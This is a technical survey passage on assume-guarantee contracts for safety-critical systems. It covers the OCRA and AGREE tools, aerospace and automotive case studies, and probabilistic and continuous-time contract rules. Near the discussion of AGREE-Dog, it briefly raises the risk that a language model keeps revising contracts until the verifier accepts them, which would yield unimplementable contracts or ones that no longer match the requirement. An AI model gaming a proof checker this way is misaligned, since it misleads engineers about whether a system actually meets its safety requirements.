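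OCRA generates proof obligations from these contracts, which are formulas that are all true exactly when the division is correct. One obligation is that the parts' contracts together imply the system's contract. This is true here because the two delays add up to 10 and the control unit stays valid throughout. The other obligations are that each part's assumptions hold. The control unit's assumptions hold because they are also assumptions of the system.

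The engineer then repeats this one level down, where the control unit consists of two redundant units and a switch. Here OCRA found a mistake in Cimatti and Tonetta's first version. Following a diagram in an earlier publication, they had defined the control unit as valid only if both redundant units were. OCRA's counterexample was a history in which a single fault made the second unit invalid, and therefore the whole control unit, although its contract requires it to be valid despite one fault. They changed "and" to "or" in the definition.

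All this can happen before any component exists. Once someone has described a component as a state machine, OCRA can check it against its contract. FBK's *OCRA Language User Guide* describes a typical session of three commands. The first checks the syntax, the second checks that each condition can be true, and the third checks the proof obligations and prints a counterexample for each one that fails.

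The brake contracts refer to continuous time, for which the problem is undecidable, so OCRA searched only for counterexamples of up to 10 steps. Finding none is weaker evidence than a proof. OCRA can produce a proof for contracts in ordinary temporal logic over discrete steps.

AGREE works in much the same way on models written in AADL, a standard language for describing the architecture of embedded systems. AGREE translates the model into the language Lustre and passes the result to a model checker (*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, 2021).

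### Loops between components

Control systems are full of feedback, so both tools need a safe way to handle components that rely on each other. AGREE puts the components of a system in a fixed order. According to Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, a proof that a component's assumption holds at a given step may use:

- the system's own assumptions, up to and including that step
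- all components' guarantees at earlier steps
- the guarantees at that step of components that come earlier in the order.

This is the same idea as McMillan's rule, which requires at least one delay in every circle of assumptions. If both bounds in the earlier sensor and controller example apply at the same instant, the component that comes first in the order cannot use the other's current guarantee, and nothing about earlier steps implies its assumption. The proof therefore fails, which is correct because these contracts allow both bounds to be violated from the start.

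Now suppose the controller comes first in the order and assumes only that the error was within 1 m at the previous step. This assumption follows from the sensor's guarantee at that step. The sensor's assumption follows from the controller's guarantee at the current step, so the proof succeeds. If the sensor came first, the proof would fail even though the vehicle is safe.

OCRA has no such order. To prove a component's assumption, it uses the system's assumption and the contracts of the other components, never the component's own contract. It also treats each contract as a statement about whole histories. OCRA would therefore still reject the pair even with a delay in the controller's assumption, because requiring at every step that the error was within 1 m at all previous steps is the same as requiring that the error is always within 1 m.

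As in the algebra of contracts, an engineer can get around this by moving the condition into the guarantee. In OCRA's language, the controller's contract could be:

```
assume:    true;
guarantee: speed <= 20 and
           always ((historically error <= 1) implies next(speed) <= 20);
```

Here `historically` means "at every step so far". With a similar contract for the sensor, the two guarantees together imply both bounds.

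Moving a condition in this way changes whether a component's surroundings must ensure it. In an example Cimatti and Tonetta give from an earlier model of the wheel brakes, the switch's contract assumed that the first unit was always selected. OCRA rejected this because nothing ensures it. The contract passed when the condition was put inside the guarantee instead. The same switches meet both versions, but only the first version requires the switch's surroundings to keep the first unit selected.

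*OCRA* (Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, 2013) presents this as a difference between the tools and describes AGREE's assumptions as "weak", meaning that they only limit when the guarantee applies. But the rules that Backes and colleagues published two years later require a proof of every component's assumption, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### A flight control system with four computers

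Backes and colleagues tested AGREE on a flight control system that NASA designed for a simulated airliner. Four computers each send a signal to every set of actuators, and the actuators in a set push on the same control surface. A failed computer sends 0, and the others compensate. If only two computers work, each doubles its signal s, so the average of 2s, 2s, 0 and 0 is still s.

The original requirement was that the aircraft keep a certain level of handling quality after one or two failures. Pilots rate handling quality subjectively, so nobody could write this as a formula. The team instead proved that the average signal always stays within fixed limits and that the number of valid signals never rises. They considered these properties necessary for meeting the requirement, but the properties don't imply it. The English version of the second property also says that the number of failed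 computers decreases, which is the opposite of the formula. AGREE can't detect this kind of error because it checks only the formula.

The model had 32 guarantees across five kinds of component. On a laptop, AGREE took 7 seconds to prove the contract for the whole system and 115 seconds for that of a single computer. The work exposed several defects in the requirements, including these:

| Found by | Defect | Outcome |
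|---|---|---|
| writing the formulas | rules for combining four sensor values covered a spread above or below the tolerance, but not one exactly equal to it | the team judged it a clear mistake |
| model checking | if two sensors disagreed, the requirement was to use a third source, but the design sometimes averaged that source with one of the sensors | experts changed the requirement |
| checking that the contract is realizable | one failure required a gain of 0 and another a gain of 1, and both could happen at once | experts decided which rule comes first |

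The second case was typical. Backes and colleagues report that when a design failed to meet its requirements, people often changed the requirements. This can be the right decision, but it means that a proof succeeds partly because people fitted the requirements to the design.

Most of these people had built AGREE, and they published no figures for hours worked or money saved. They say that much of their effort went into finding reasonable formulas for the English requirements, and that many early formulas turned out to be wrong once they received descriptions of the components' interfaces. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) cites this difficulty as a reason to formalize requirements in detail from the start.

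### Proofs from impossible contracts

A tool can prove a system correct from contracts that no component could meet. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a graduate class that used AGREE. Six teams of four students wrote contracts for the two parts of a microwave oven's software and used them to prove three safety requirements. All six teams succeeded, but only one had written contracts that could be implemented.

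One team's contract for an oven required the remaining time to fall during cooking and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. No software can do both if the keypad is enabled during cooking. The proof of the safety requirements succeeded partly because the contract allowed no behaviour in that situation, and therefore none that could violate them. AGREE already had a consistency check, but it only tested whether the guarantees could be met in some environment. It must be possible to meet them in every environment that satisfies the contract's assumption.

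Gacek and colleagues therefore added a check for dead ends. A component reaches a dead end when it has kept its contract so far but some permitted input leaves it with no permitted output. The contract is realizable if no history of up to n steps from a starting state reaches a dead end, and no history of n steps from any other state does. The check can raise false alarms, because a component might avoid a dead end by making a different choice earlier.

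They ran it on 20 contracts from the flight control system, a pump for pain medication and the students' ovens. It found 11 realizable and seven unrealizable, each in under two seconds, and ran out of time on two. The researchers confirmed all seven problems by hand. The older consistency check had missed a conflict in the pump, where one guarantee required zero flow in certain modes and another could require a small positive flow during an alarm.

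### Five designs for an airliner's brakes

AIR6110 is an aerospace industry document that shows how to develop a safe system, using the example of the wheel brakes on an imaginary airliner. It works through four successive designs by hand. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues at FBK and Boeing rebuilt all four with OCRA and related tools and added a fifth (*Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, 2015). Each model had 100 to 169 components and 121 to 142 contracts.

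They verified each design both as a whole, with two different model checking methods, and through its contracts:

| Design | Whole system, faster method | Through contracts | Through contracts, all checks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 s | 1,428 s | 440 s |
| 2 | 153 s | 103 s | 24 s |
| 2, revised | 153 s | 34 s | 1.4 s |
| 3 | 159 s | 74 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 159 s | 31 s | 1.8 s |

Contracts made verification between 1.5 and five times as fast for four designs, but verifying the simplest one took 37 times as long with them. Almost all the extra time went into checking that the contracts at each level implied the contracts at the level above. These times exclude the work of writing more than 100 contracts per design. On these figures, savings in computing time alone would hardly justify using contracts for a system of this size.

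The contracts made it easier to reuse work. Designs 3 and 4 share most of their components, so the team could analyze a variant without starting again. Contracts also helped with fault trees, which show the combinations of faults that can cause an accident. When the team computed these trees from the whole model, 61 of 3,150 computations exceeded the ten-hour limit. Fault trees built from contracts took a few minutes, but they may include harmless combinations, and the team could not measure how many.

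The most important result was finding a flaw in design 2. Its emergency pressure reservoir is placed so that a fault in it could apply the brakes unintentionally. AIR6110 reports this problem only for design 3, after its engineers had compared ways to make the control system cheaper. The revised design 2 shows that they could have fixed it earlier. This is good evidence for formal models, but not specifically for contracts, because checking the whole system gave the same results.

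The models are also much simpler than real brakes. Pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, a wheel is either rolling or stopped, and the reservoir never runs out.

### DARPA's programmes

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, has funded AGREE's development through several programmes. One of these, HACMS, ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to build vehicles that resist cyberattacks. Engineers used AGREE to check the software architecture of a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter.

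A separate team of professional attackers tested the results of HACMS, so its evidence is more independent than that from the studies above. In one test, the attackers started with access to part of the helicopter's mission computer and had six weeks, but they couldn't break out into the rest of the system. The design also relied on seL4, an operating system kernel with a computer-checked proof of correctness that keeps programs apart, and on languages that prevent common memory errors. The combination withstood the attack, but the test didn't measure how much the contracts contributed.

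A later programme, CASE, focused on adding security to existing designs. Collins Aerospace's tools let an engineer insert a filter that blocks malformed messages before they reach a vulnerable component. The filter's contract guarantees well-formed messages, and AGREE uses this guarantee to discharge the component's assumption. The tools can also generate the filter's code from its contract, so nobody has to write it by hand and then verify it.

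DARPA's current programme in this area, PROVERS, began in 2024. It aims to make such methods usable by engineers who do not specialise in formal verification, and to keep proofs up to date as software changes.

### Trucks and ISO 26262

Carmakers have something close to contracts in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. It lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which vehicle will use it, as long as the supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle. The carmaker must then check that these assumptions hold. The standard also requires engineers to break each safety goal down into requirements on smaller and smaller parts.

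Jonas Westman and Mattias Nyberg, working with the Swedish truck maker Scania, proposed in 2013 to treat these requirements as contracts. A requirement on a part becomes a guarantee, and what the part needs from other parts becomes an assumption. Checking refinement then tests whether the smaller requirements are enough to achieve the safety goal, which engineers otherwise judge by review.

Westman and Nyberg used Scania's fuel gauge as one of their examples. Drivers need the gauge to match the amount of fuel in the tank, but the software that calculates the level only receives a signal from a sensor. If a contract could mention only the software's inputs and outputs, it couldn't express what the driver needs. Westman and Nyberg therefore allowed the software's guarantee to refer to the amount of fuel itself, under the assumption that the sensor's signal matches it.

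Nyberg and colleagues reported in 2018 on six case studies, done over eight years, applying formal verification to safety-critical software at Scania. They had some successes but had not managed to introduce it on a larger scale. Scania had no tool to sell, so this is some of the more useful evidence about adoption, although it concerns formal verification in general as well as contracts.

### Autosar and shared processors

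Many carmakers and suppliers use Autosar, a standard architecture for vehicle software. With Autosar, engineers connect the software components first and decide later which of the vehicle's computers will run each one. In a 2015 report on applications of contracts, Benveniste and colleagues studied how this affects timing and found that some of the steps Autosar recommends cannot be refinements.

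Suppose two components each guarantee a response within 10 milliseconds and each need 6 milliseconds of processor time. On separate computers, both can meet their contracts. If the carmaker puts them on the same computer and both start at once, the work takes 12 milliseconds and at least one of them is late. Neither supplier has made a mistake. The contracts contained nothing about the processor, so sharing it could break a guarantee that had been true until then.

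A contract could avoid this by assuming a certain share of processor time, but the carmaker would then have to fix each component's share before ordering the component, and Autosar leaves that decision until later. Benveniste and colleagues instead showed how to precisely bound the risk that remains until integration. Suppliers can then work separately, but the carmaker still has to check the timing of the whole system at the end.

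### What stands in the way

Writing the contracts seems to be the largest obstacle. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) notes that practitioners consistently rank producing specifications among the hardest parts of system design. A tool adds to this work by requiring contracts at every level. The German research institute fortiss connected OCRA to its modelling tool AutoFOCUS3. According to its developers' note *rework OCRA refinement*, users had to define many contracts, and those at the lower levels largely repeated what the components did. The developers propose letting users skip the intermediate contracts and check a group of components directly.

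OCRA's own developers give more favourable reports. Cimatti and colleagues describe the feedback from trials on satellite software as "very positive", especially about what the language could express and how quickly the checks ran. The trials also led them to make counterexamples easier to read. But Bozzano and colleagues still wanted better explanations of why a set of contracts fails to imply the one above it. A counterexample gives one history in which something goes wrong, but the engineer still has to work out which of several contracts to change.

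Engineers' lack of training is another obstacle. In a 2020 survey of 130 experts by Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol, about 70% named it as a factor limiting the use of formal methods in industry. The respondents were specialists in these methods and may be inclined to blame training rather than the methods themselves.

Legacy code is harder to verify because it comes without contracts. At Scania, requirements typically described a whole software module, but a verifier that checks one function at a time needs a contract for every function in the module. Researchers at Scania and at KTH in Stockholm have since worked on inferring the missing contracts automatically.

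A proof about contracts does not show that the delivered software meets them. Backes and colleagues could compare only some of their components with an implementation. When a component comes from a supplier, the carmaker or aircraft maker often has to rely on tests to check it. One way to check code against its contracts more rigorously is to carry them over from the model. Kansas State University's HAMR tools generate program code from an architecture model, along with contracts that a program verifier can check.

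### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Most published uses of these tools are still research projects, often with the tools' developers on the team. AGREE continues to develop mainly through DARPA's programmes. The latest version of OCRA on FBK's website dates from 2021.

Contracts may reach more engineers through SysML v2, a new version of a widely used language for modelling systems, which its standards body adopted in 2025. A requirement in SysML v2 can have separate assumed and required conditions. Leaving out units, the sensor's contract could be:

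```
requirement def SensorAccuracy {
  subject car : Vehicle;
  assume constraint { car.speed <= 20 }
  require constraint { car.distanceError <= 1 }
}
```

The language treats this as an implication, so it doesn't require anyone to prove that the assumption holds. An engineer still needs a tool like AGREE or OCRA to generate that proof obligation. But companies that already write requirements in this form would have much of a contract written before they use such a tool.

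Language models could reduce the work of writing and repairing contracts. Collins Aerospace developed AGREE-Dog, an assistant that uses a language model to explain AGREE's counterexamples and suggest changes to the system model or its contracts. The engineer applies a change and runs AGREE again, so a bad suggestion often shows up as another failed proof.

However, a suggestion can be bad even when the proof succeeds. Gacek and colleagues found that engineers who want to complete a proof can end up changing contracts until nobody can implement them, and a language model that keeps revising contracts until AGREE accepts them could do the same. AGREE's realizability check would catch many of these cases. It wouldn't catch a contract that can be implemented but no longer matches the original requirement, so someone who knows the system still has to compare the two.

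## Contracts with probabilities

The contracts described so far require a component to satisfy its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. Few physical components can do this. Sensors occasionally return wrong readings and networks sometimes lose messages, so an engineer can often promise only that a component satisfies its guarantee with a certain probability. Combining proofs about components then also requires combining these probabilities.

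### Adding up failures

Suppose a system works whenever all ten of its parts work, and each part fails with probability at most 0.001 per mission. The probability that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the ten failure probabilities, which is at most 0.01, so the system works with probability at least 0.99. This holds however the failures are related, because the sum counts a mission once for each part that fails, so missions with several failures can only make it too large.

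When each of 1,000 parts fails with probability 0.001, the failure probabilities sum to 1, which is useless as an upper bound on the probability that the system fails. If the failures are independent, the system works with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If all the parts fail in the same storms and never otherwise, it works with probability 0.999. If no two parts ever fail in the same mission, some part fails in every mission.

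Common causes like the storms are more dangerous when one part is a backup for another. If two sensors each fail with probability 0.001 per mission and the vehicle needs only one of them, independent failures would disable both in one mission in a million. If the sensors always fail together, in the same fog, both fail in one mission in a thousand, so the backup doesn't reduce the risk.

The probability that parts acting in sequence all succeed is the probability that the first succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require independence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots that a language model controls. One layer of checks compares the robot's plan with its instructions, another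 decides whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and a third enforces limits while it moves. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each layer succeeds with probability 0.99 given that the earlier ones did, all three succeed with probability 0.99^3, or about 0.9703. Adding three separate failure probabilities of 0.01 gives a total of at most 0.03, and so almost the same bound on success, 0.97.

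### A bound for each step of a loop

The chain rule also works for components that rely on each other, such as the sensor and the controller. The earlier proof went step by step, and each contract applied only while both bounds had held so far. Suppose the probability that either bound fails at the next step, given that both have held so far, is at most one in a million. At 20 steps a second, an hour has 72,000 steps, so both bounds hold for the whole hour with probability at least 0.999999^72,000, or about 0.93.

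A failure rate of one in a million per step therefore allows a 7% chance of failure per hour. To get this down to 0.1%, the engineers would need a rate of about 1.4 in 100 million.

### Why a measured probability may not carry over

Suppose that in tests, one sensor reading in 1,000 was off by more than 1 m. All these bad readings came when the test vehicle was moving at 18 to 20 m/s. It spent 1% of its time at those speeds, and one reading in ten was bad during that time. If the controller in the finished vehicle spends half its time at these speeds, one reading in 20 will be bad. The sensor's assumption, that the speed is within 20 m/s, is true in both cases. But the controller has changed how often each permitted speed occurs, which changes the sensor's failure rate.

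A contract can deal with this by giving a failure probability that holds for every permitted input, which here would be one in ten. Alternatively, its assumption can limit how often the difficult inputs occur, but then someone has to prove that the other components keep within that limit.

A system's surroundings can also change after it goes into use. Bensalem and colleagues list this drift as an open problem for their contracts, along with how to estimate the probabilities from past runs that are not independent samples.

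### A rule for probabilistic automata

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, introduced a rule whose assumptions are themselves statements about probability:

```
from      M1 satisfies A with probability at least a
and       M2 satisfies G with probability at least g,
          if A holds with probability at least a
conclude  M1 ∥ M2 satisfies G with probability at least g
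```

M1 and M2 are probabilistic automata, state machines in which an action can lead to several next states, each with a known probability. Often more than one action is possible, and the model gives no probabilities for the choice between them. The choice may depend on the environment or on which component moves first. A scheduler is a rule that makes all these choices. It can use the whole history so far and can choose at random. Once we fix a scheduler, every event has a definite probability.

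The first premise must be true under every scheduler for M1, and the second under every scheduler for M2 that makes A hold with probability at least a. Schedulers for M2 can represent anything M2's surroundings might do, so the second premise covers every input distribution that A allows.

In their example, a sensor detects a fault and tells a device to shut down. It should send a warning first, but it skips the warning with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning but fails with probability 0.1 without one. Let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown command" and G be "the device never fails". The sensor satisfies A with probability 0.8.

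With a scheduler that sends the warning with probability y, the device alone fails with probability 0.1 × (1 − y). If y is at least 0.8, this is at most 0.02, so the rule proves G with probability at least 0.98. Here that is also the exact answer for the whole system. If we had counted every missed warning as a failure, we could have proved a bound of only 0.8.

A computer checks the second premise by searching for a scheduler that makes it false. In the example, such a scheduler would have to satisfy A with probability at least 0.8 and make the device fail with probability above 0.02. A scheduler can do the first by always sending the warning, or the second by never sending it. Checking whether one scheduler can do both is a problem in multi-objective model checking. The tool turns it into a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, and solves it in time polynomial in the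 size of the component and the automata for A and G.

To prove that the rule is sound, we start from any scheduler for the whole system and construct from it a scheduler for M1 alone. This scheduler makes each choice with the same probability as M1 makes it in the whole system after the same history of M1. Every event that involves only M1's actions then has the same probability under both schedulers, so by the first premise A holds with probability at least a in the whole system. We can do the same for M2, and the second premise then gives the conclusion. The scheduler for M1 may sometimes leave M1 waiting forever, but this can't violate a safety property, and the rule allows only safety properties.

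### Independence, loops and averages

In the model, when two components take a step together, their random outcomes are independent given the history so far. If both components depend on the same power supply, the model has to include the supply, or the computed probabilities will be wrong.

Another rule uses the independence of components that have no actions in common. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate it with coin flips. If we know only that each of n coins avoids tails with probability 1/2, we can conclude only that at least one avoids tails with probability at least 1/2. If the coins are independent, the probability is 1 − 1/2^n, which is over 0.999 for ten coins.

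They also give a rule that they call circular. Its premises are that M2 satisfies A2 without any assumption, M1 satisfies A1 assuming A2, and M2 satisfies G assuming A1. The argument goes from M2 to M1 and back, but it starts from A2, which M2 guarantees unconditionally. Neither the sensor nor the controller in the running example can guarantee its bound unconditionally, so the rule doesn't directly apply to them.

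As in the algebra of contracts, it helps to move the condition into the guarantee. Suppose each component, whatever its environment does, has a probability of at most 0.035 of breaking its bound at some step in an hour after both bounds have held at every earlier step. If either bound fails during the hour, at least one component does this at the first failure. Both bounds therefore hold for the whole hour with probability at least 0.93.

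In *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2013), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extended the rules to liveness properties and to averages, such as expected time or energy use. For these, the rules consider only schedulers under which every component keeps taking steps, because a component that waits forever would be a problem.

In one example, a machine does two jobs, each of which is either slow or fast. A slow job takes 3 seconds. A fast attempt takes 1 second but fails one time in ten and has to be repeated, so a fast job takes 10/9 seconds on average. The machine's contract assumes that its controller requests at most 0.5 slow jobs on average, and guarantees an average total time of at most 19/6 seconds. Two fast jobs take 20/9 seconds on average, and replacing an average of 0.5 fast jobs with slow ones adds 17/18 of a second.

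### Experiments

Kwiatkowska and colleagues added their method to the model checker PRISM and compared it with PRISM's check of the whole system. One test case was a consensus algorithm, in which several processes agree on a value with the help of random coin flips. Another was Zeroconf, a protocol by which a computer joining a network picks an address and sends probes to find out whether another machine already uses it. These are some of the 2013 results:

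| Problem | States in whole model | Time, whole | Time, divided | Failure probability, whole | Bound, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 3 processes, 3 rounds | 1.4 million | 3,589 s | 24 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds | 150 million | 20,372 s | 200 s | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| The same with longer coin protocols | 2 billion | out of memory | 243 s | unknown | 0.0006 |
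| Zeroconf, 8 probes, address already in use | 1.9 million | 142 s | 32 s | about 1 in a billion | 9 in a million |
| Zeroconf, 2 probes, not finished by a deadline | 0.7 million | 14 s | 20 s | 6 in 100,000 | 21 in 100,000 |

The consensus algorithm divides well because the coin protocols for different rounds don't communicate with each other. The researchers analysed them separately and used the results as an assumption about the rest. The benefits were smaller for Zeroconf. The divided method was slightly slower on most properties, and with eight probes its bound was almost 10,000 times the true probability. That bound is still correct, but it could lead an engineer to reject a good design.

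The times don't include finding the assumptions, which the researchers wrote by hand. Lu Feng, Kwiatkowska and David Parker adapted the L* learning algorithm to find such assumptions automatically.

### One probability for the whole contract

Another approach uses the assumption-guarantee pairs from the algebra of contracts and attaches a single probability to each contract. Benoît Delahaye and Benoît Caillaud defined satisfaction, composition and refinement for probabilistic contracts in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008). If two components keep their contracts with probabilities of at least 0.99 and 0.98, both contracts hold with probability at least 0.97, by the same arithmetic as for the ten parts.

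The probability that a component satisfies its contract can be misleading if the contract's assumption is rarely true. Suppose an emergency brake's contract assumes that a pedestrian steps into the road and guarantees that the car stops in time. If a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 1,000, a brake that never works still satisfies its contract on 99.9% of trips, because the assumption is false on those trips. The buyer needs to know the probability that the car stops in time given that a pedestrian steps out. Bensalem and colleagues mention refinements of probabilistic contracts that deal with conditional probabilities.

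It also matters whether a probability applies to each moment or to the whole run. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) writes assumptions and guarantees in a temporal logic for signals that vary randomly. In a logic of this kind, an engineer could require that at every step the speed is at most 20 m/s with probability 0.999. Over an hour of 72,000 steps, this allows 72 violations on average. It is far stricter to require, with the same probability, that the speed stays at or below 20 m/s for the whole hour.

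Anton Hampus and Mattias Nyberg published *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* in 2024. Nyberg is known for the contracts for Scania's trucks described earlier.

### Probabilities known only within a range

Engineers rarely know a failure probability exactly. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) investigated which of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' rules remain sound when the probabilities are uncertain, and found that the answer depends on the kind of uncertainty.

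In some models, the probabilities depend on unknown parameters that stay fixed throughout a run. The rules carry over to these models, and the conclusion holds for all parameter values that every premise covers. A shared parameter can also represent a common cause. For example, more radio interference can make a sender, a channel and a receiver less reliable at once.

Mertens and colleagues add a rule for how the result depends on a parameter. If raising the parameter never lowers the probability of the desired property in either component, under any scheduler, then raising it never lowers that probability in the whole system. An engineer therefore has to check only the parameter's lowest value.

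In the other kind of model, each probability can be anywhere in a range and can change from step to step. An imaginary opponent called nature picks the values. Mertens and colleagues proved that the one-way rule and the rule called circular are sound for safety properties under two conditions:

1. Nature can use the whole history when it picks a value.
2. The permitted probabilities are convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 meets this condition, but a choice between exactly 0.1 and exactly 0.9 does not.

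Nature's choices then work like a scheduler's, so the original proof applies.

Without the first condition, the one-way rule can fail. In one of their examples, a component comes to the same fork twice, and the bad outcome is that it goes left the first time and right the second. The probability q of going left is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature has to use the same q both times, the bad outcome has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. But in the composed system, the other component changes state between the two visits, so the visits happen in different joint states and nature can pick a different q for each. If q is 0.9 on the first visit and 0.1 on the second, the bad outcome has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

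In practice, an unknown failure rate is often a fixed number, but an engineer who verifies each component for every fixed value can't safely combine the results with this rule. It is safe to prove the components correct for probabilities that can vary with the history, which include fixed ones, or to use a parameter that has the same value everywhere.

The second condition is necessary because nature's choices can depend on random events elsewhere in the system. Suppose a component flips a coin that comes up heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.9. If nature picks 0.9 whenever another component's fair coin has just come up heads, and 0.1 otherwise, the first coin's overall probability of heads is 0.5. A proof for only 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't cover this case, but a proof for every probability from 0.1 to 0.9 does.

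A common shortcut for composing models whose probabilities are intervals computes a separate interval for each joint state, and so loses the connections between their probabilities. In another example from the paper, a component enters a certain state with probability at most 0.9. The shortcut allows this state to occur with probability 0.9 together with one state of the other component and 0.05 together with another, a total of 0.95, which is impossible for the real components. The rule's conclusion is false for the shortcut's model but true for the real system, so checking that model directly could raise a false alarm that the proof from the parts avoids.

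## Contracts for continuous physical models

The earlier proof that the sensor and the controller can rely on each other divided time into steps, but physical motion is continuous. Engineers usually model a vehicle with differential equations, which give the rate at which its speed and position change at every instant. Between any two instants there is always another, so a proof about such a model can't proceed from one instant to the next.

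### Failure without a first moment

Suppose both bounds hold up to and including 5 seconds, when the vehicle is travelling at exactly 20 m/s with an error of exactly 1 m. Speed and error then both rise smoothly. At 5.1 seconds both bounds have failed, but they had already failed at 5.05 seconds, and before that at 5.025 seconds. An earlier failure precedes any moment after 5 seconds, so neither bound has a first moment of failure, and we can't ask which component broke its guarantee first.

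Contracts with a delay don't help here either. Suppose the controller must stay at or below 20 m/s at each time t if the error was within 1 m at every time before t. The controller may then exceed 20 m/s at 5.1 seconds, because the error was already too large at 5.05 seconds. The sensor may likewise exceed its error limit, and the same argument applies at every other time after 5 seconds.

### Weak and strong satisfaction

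Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, distinguish two ways of meeting a contract:

- A component satisfies its contract weakly if, whenever the assumption has held up to and including time t, the guarantee has too.
- It satisfies the contract strongly if, in addition, its outputs meet the guarantee at the start whatever the other components do, and continue to meet it until t + δ, for some δ greater than 0.

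The value of δ can differ between behaviours and between times.

Weak satisfaction is enough if the connections between components form no loops, because we can start with the components that depend on no others and work forwards. If there is a loop, weak satisfaction may prove nothing. In Saoud and colleagues' counterexample, a component outputs its internal value x, which starts at 0 and grows at the rate √w, where w is the input. The contract assumes that the input is always 0 and guarantees that the output is always 0. The component satisfies the contract weakly, since x doesn't grow while the input is 0.

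Connecting the output to the component's own input makes x grow at the rate √x. One solution is that x stays at 0 forever. Another is x = t²/4, which grows at the rate t/2 = √(t²/4). In this second solution the output leaves 0 immediately, but so does the input, so the component hasn't broken its contract.

For networks with loops, the conclusion is sound under these conditions:

1. Every component satisfies its contract at least weakly, and at least one component in each loop satisfies it strongly.
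2. The components' guarantees imply the assumptions of the components they feed.
3. If a component's output guarantee has held at every time before t, it also holds at t.
4. Any assumption about the world outside the network is, in effect, a safety property.

To prove this, let T be the latest time up to which all the guarantees hold. By the third condition, they also hold at T itself. The strong component in each loop then satisfies its guarantee until T + δ, and by weak satisfaction so do the other components in the loop, one after another. The guarantees therefore hold beyond T, which contradicts the choice of T unless the behaviour ends there. As with time steps, one delay in each loop is enough.

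The third condition is necessary because δ can shrink. Extensions of 1/2 second, 1/4 second, 1/8 second and so on never add up to more than one second. A bound of "at most 20 m/s" meets the condition if speed changes continuously, but "below 20 m/s" doesn't, because the speed can stay below 20 until time t and reach 20 at t. Saoud and colleagues describe a component that copies its input to its output and both assumes and guarantees a value strictly between −1 and 1. The component satisfies this contract strongly because the signals are continuous. If its output is connected to its input, it can produce any continuous signal that starts at 0, including one that rises past 1.

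*Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a stricter notion in which the same δ works at all times. A proof can then cover time in intervals of length δ, so ordinary induction works again.

### Getting strong satisfaction from a margin

In the counterexample, a small change to the component is enough, such as updating its output only at sampling instants or adding a fixed delay to the output. With sampling, the output stays at 0 until the next sample, so δ is the time left until then.

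Engineers can also leave the component unchanged and prove slightly more about it. Suppose the error changes continuously, and the controller's engineers prove that speed stays within 20 m/s for errors of up to 1.1 m instead of 1 m. If the error has been within 1 m up to time t, it will stay within 1.1 m for at least a short time afterwards, so the speed will stay within 20 m/s for that time. The controller therefore satisfies its original contract strongly, as long as the speed is within the bound at the start. This method doesn't require calculating δ or adding a margin to the sensor's proof.

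According to *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022), a component that would remain safe even if its motion were slightly disturbed also satisfies its contract strongly, under some technical conditions.

Many physical models don't need a margin. The counterexample depends on the square root, whose slope is infinite at 0, so that a tiny input has a disproportionately large effect. Saoud and colleagues proved that weak satisfaction is enough, even on loops, if:

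- the contracts require variables to stay within fixed ranges that include their endpoints
- the rates of change are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the state or the inputs alters them by at most a fixed multiple of that change
- each output depends on the component's state, not directly on its current input, and is also Lipschitz.

In one example, two values move towards each other, like the temperatures of adjoining rooms. If both rooms start between 0 and 30 degrees, they stay in that range. A room at 30 degrees can't get warmer while the other is at 30 or below, and a room at 0 can't get colder while the other is at 0 or above. This argument depends only on the direction of change at the edge of the range, so it works even though each room relies on the other. Without the Lipschitz condition, the argument fails. In the counterexample, x can leave its permitted range from x = 0 even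 though its rate of change there is 0.

### The small-gain condition

Engineers often know more than a single bound for each component. They may know how fast one component's error grows with the other's. Let e1 and e2 be the largest errors of two components, and suppose that

```
e1 ≤ a + b × e2
e2 ≤ c + d × e1
```

where none of the four constants is negative. The constants b and d are the gains. Substituting the second line into the first gives e1 ≤ a + bc + bd × e1. If both errors are finite and bd is less than 1, we can subtract bd × e1 from both sides and divide by 1 − bd:

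```
e1 ≤ (a + bc) / (1 − bd)
```

The requirement that bd < 1 is the small-gain condition, which control engineers have long used to prove that feedback systems are stable. With a = c = 1 and b = d = 0.5, the bound is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2, and by symmetry e2 is also at most 2.

With b = d = 1.1, the inequalities don't bound the errors. If both errors are 1,000, each inequality only requires 1,000 to be at most 1 + 1.1 × 1,000 = 1,101, which is true. Both inequalities also hold if the errors are both a million, or any other number.

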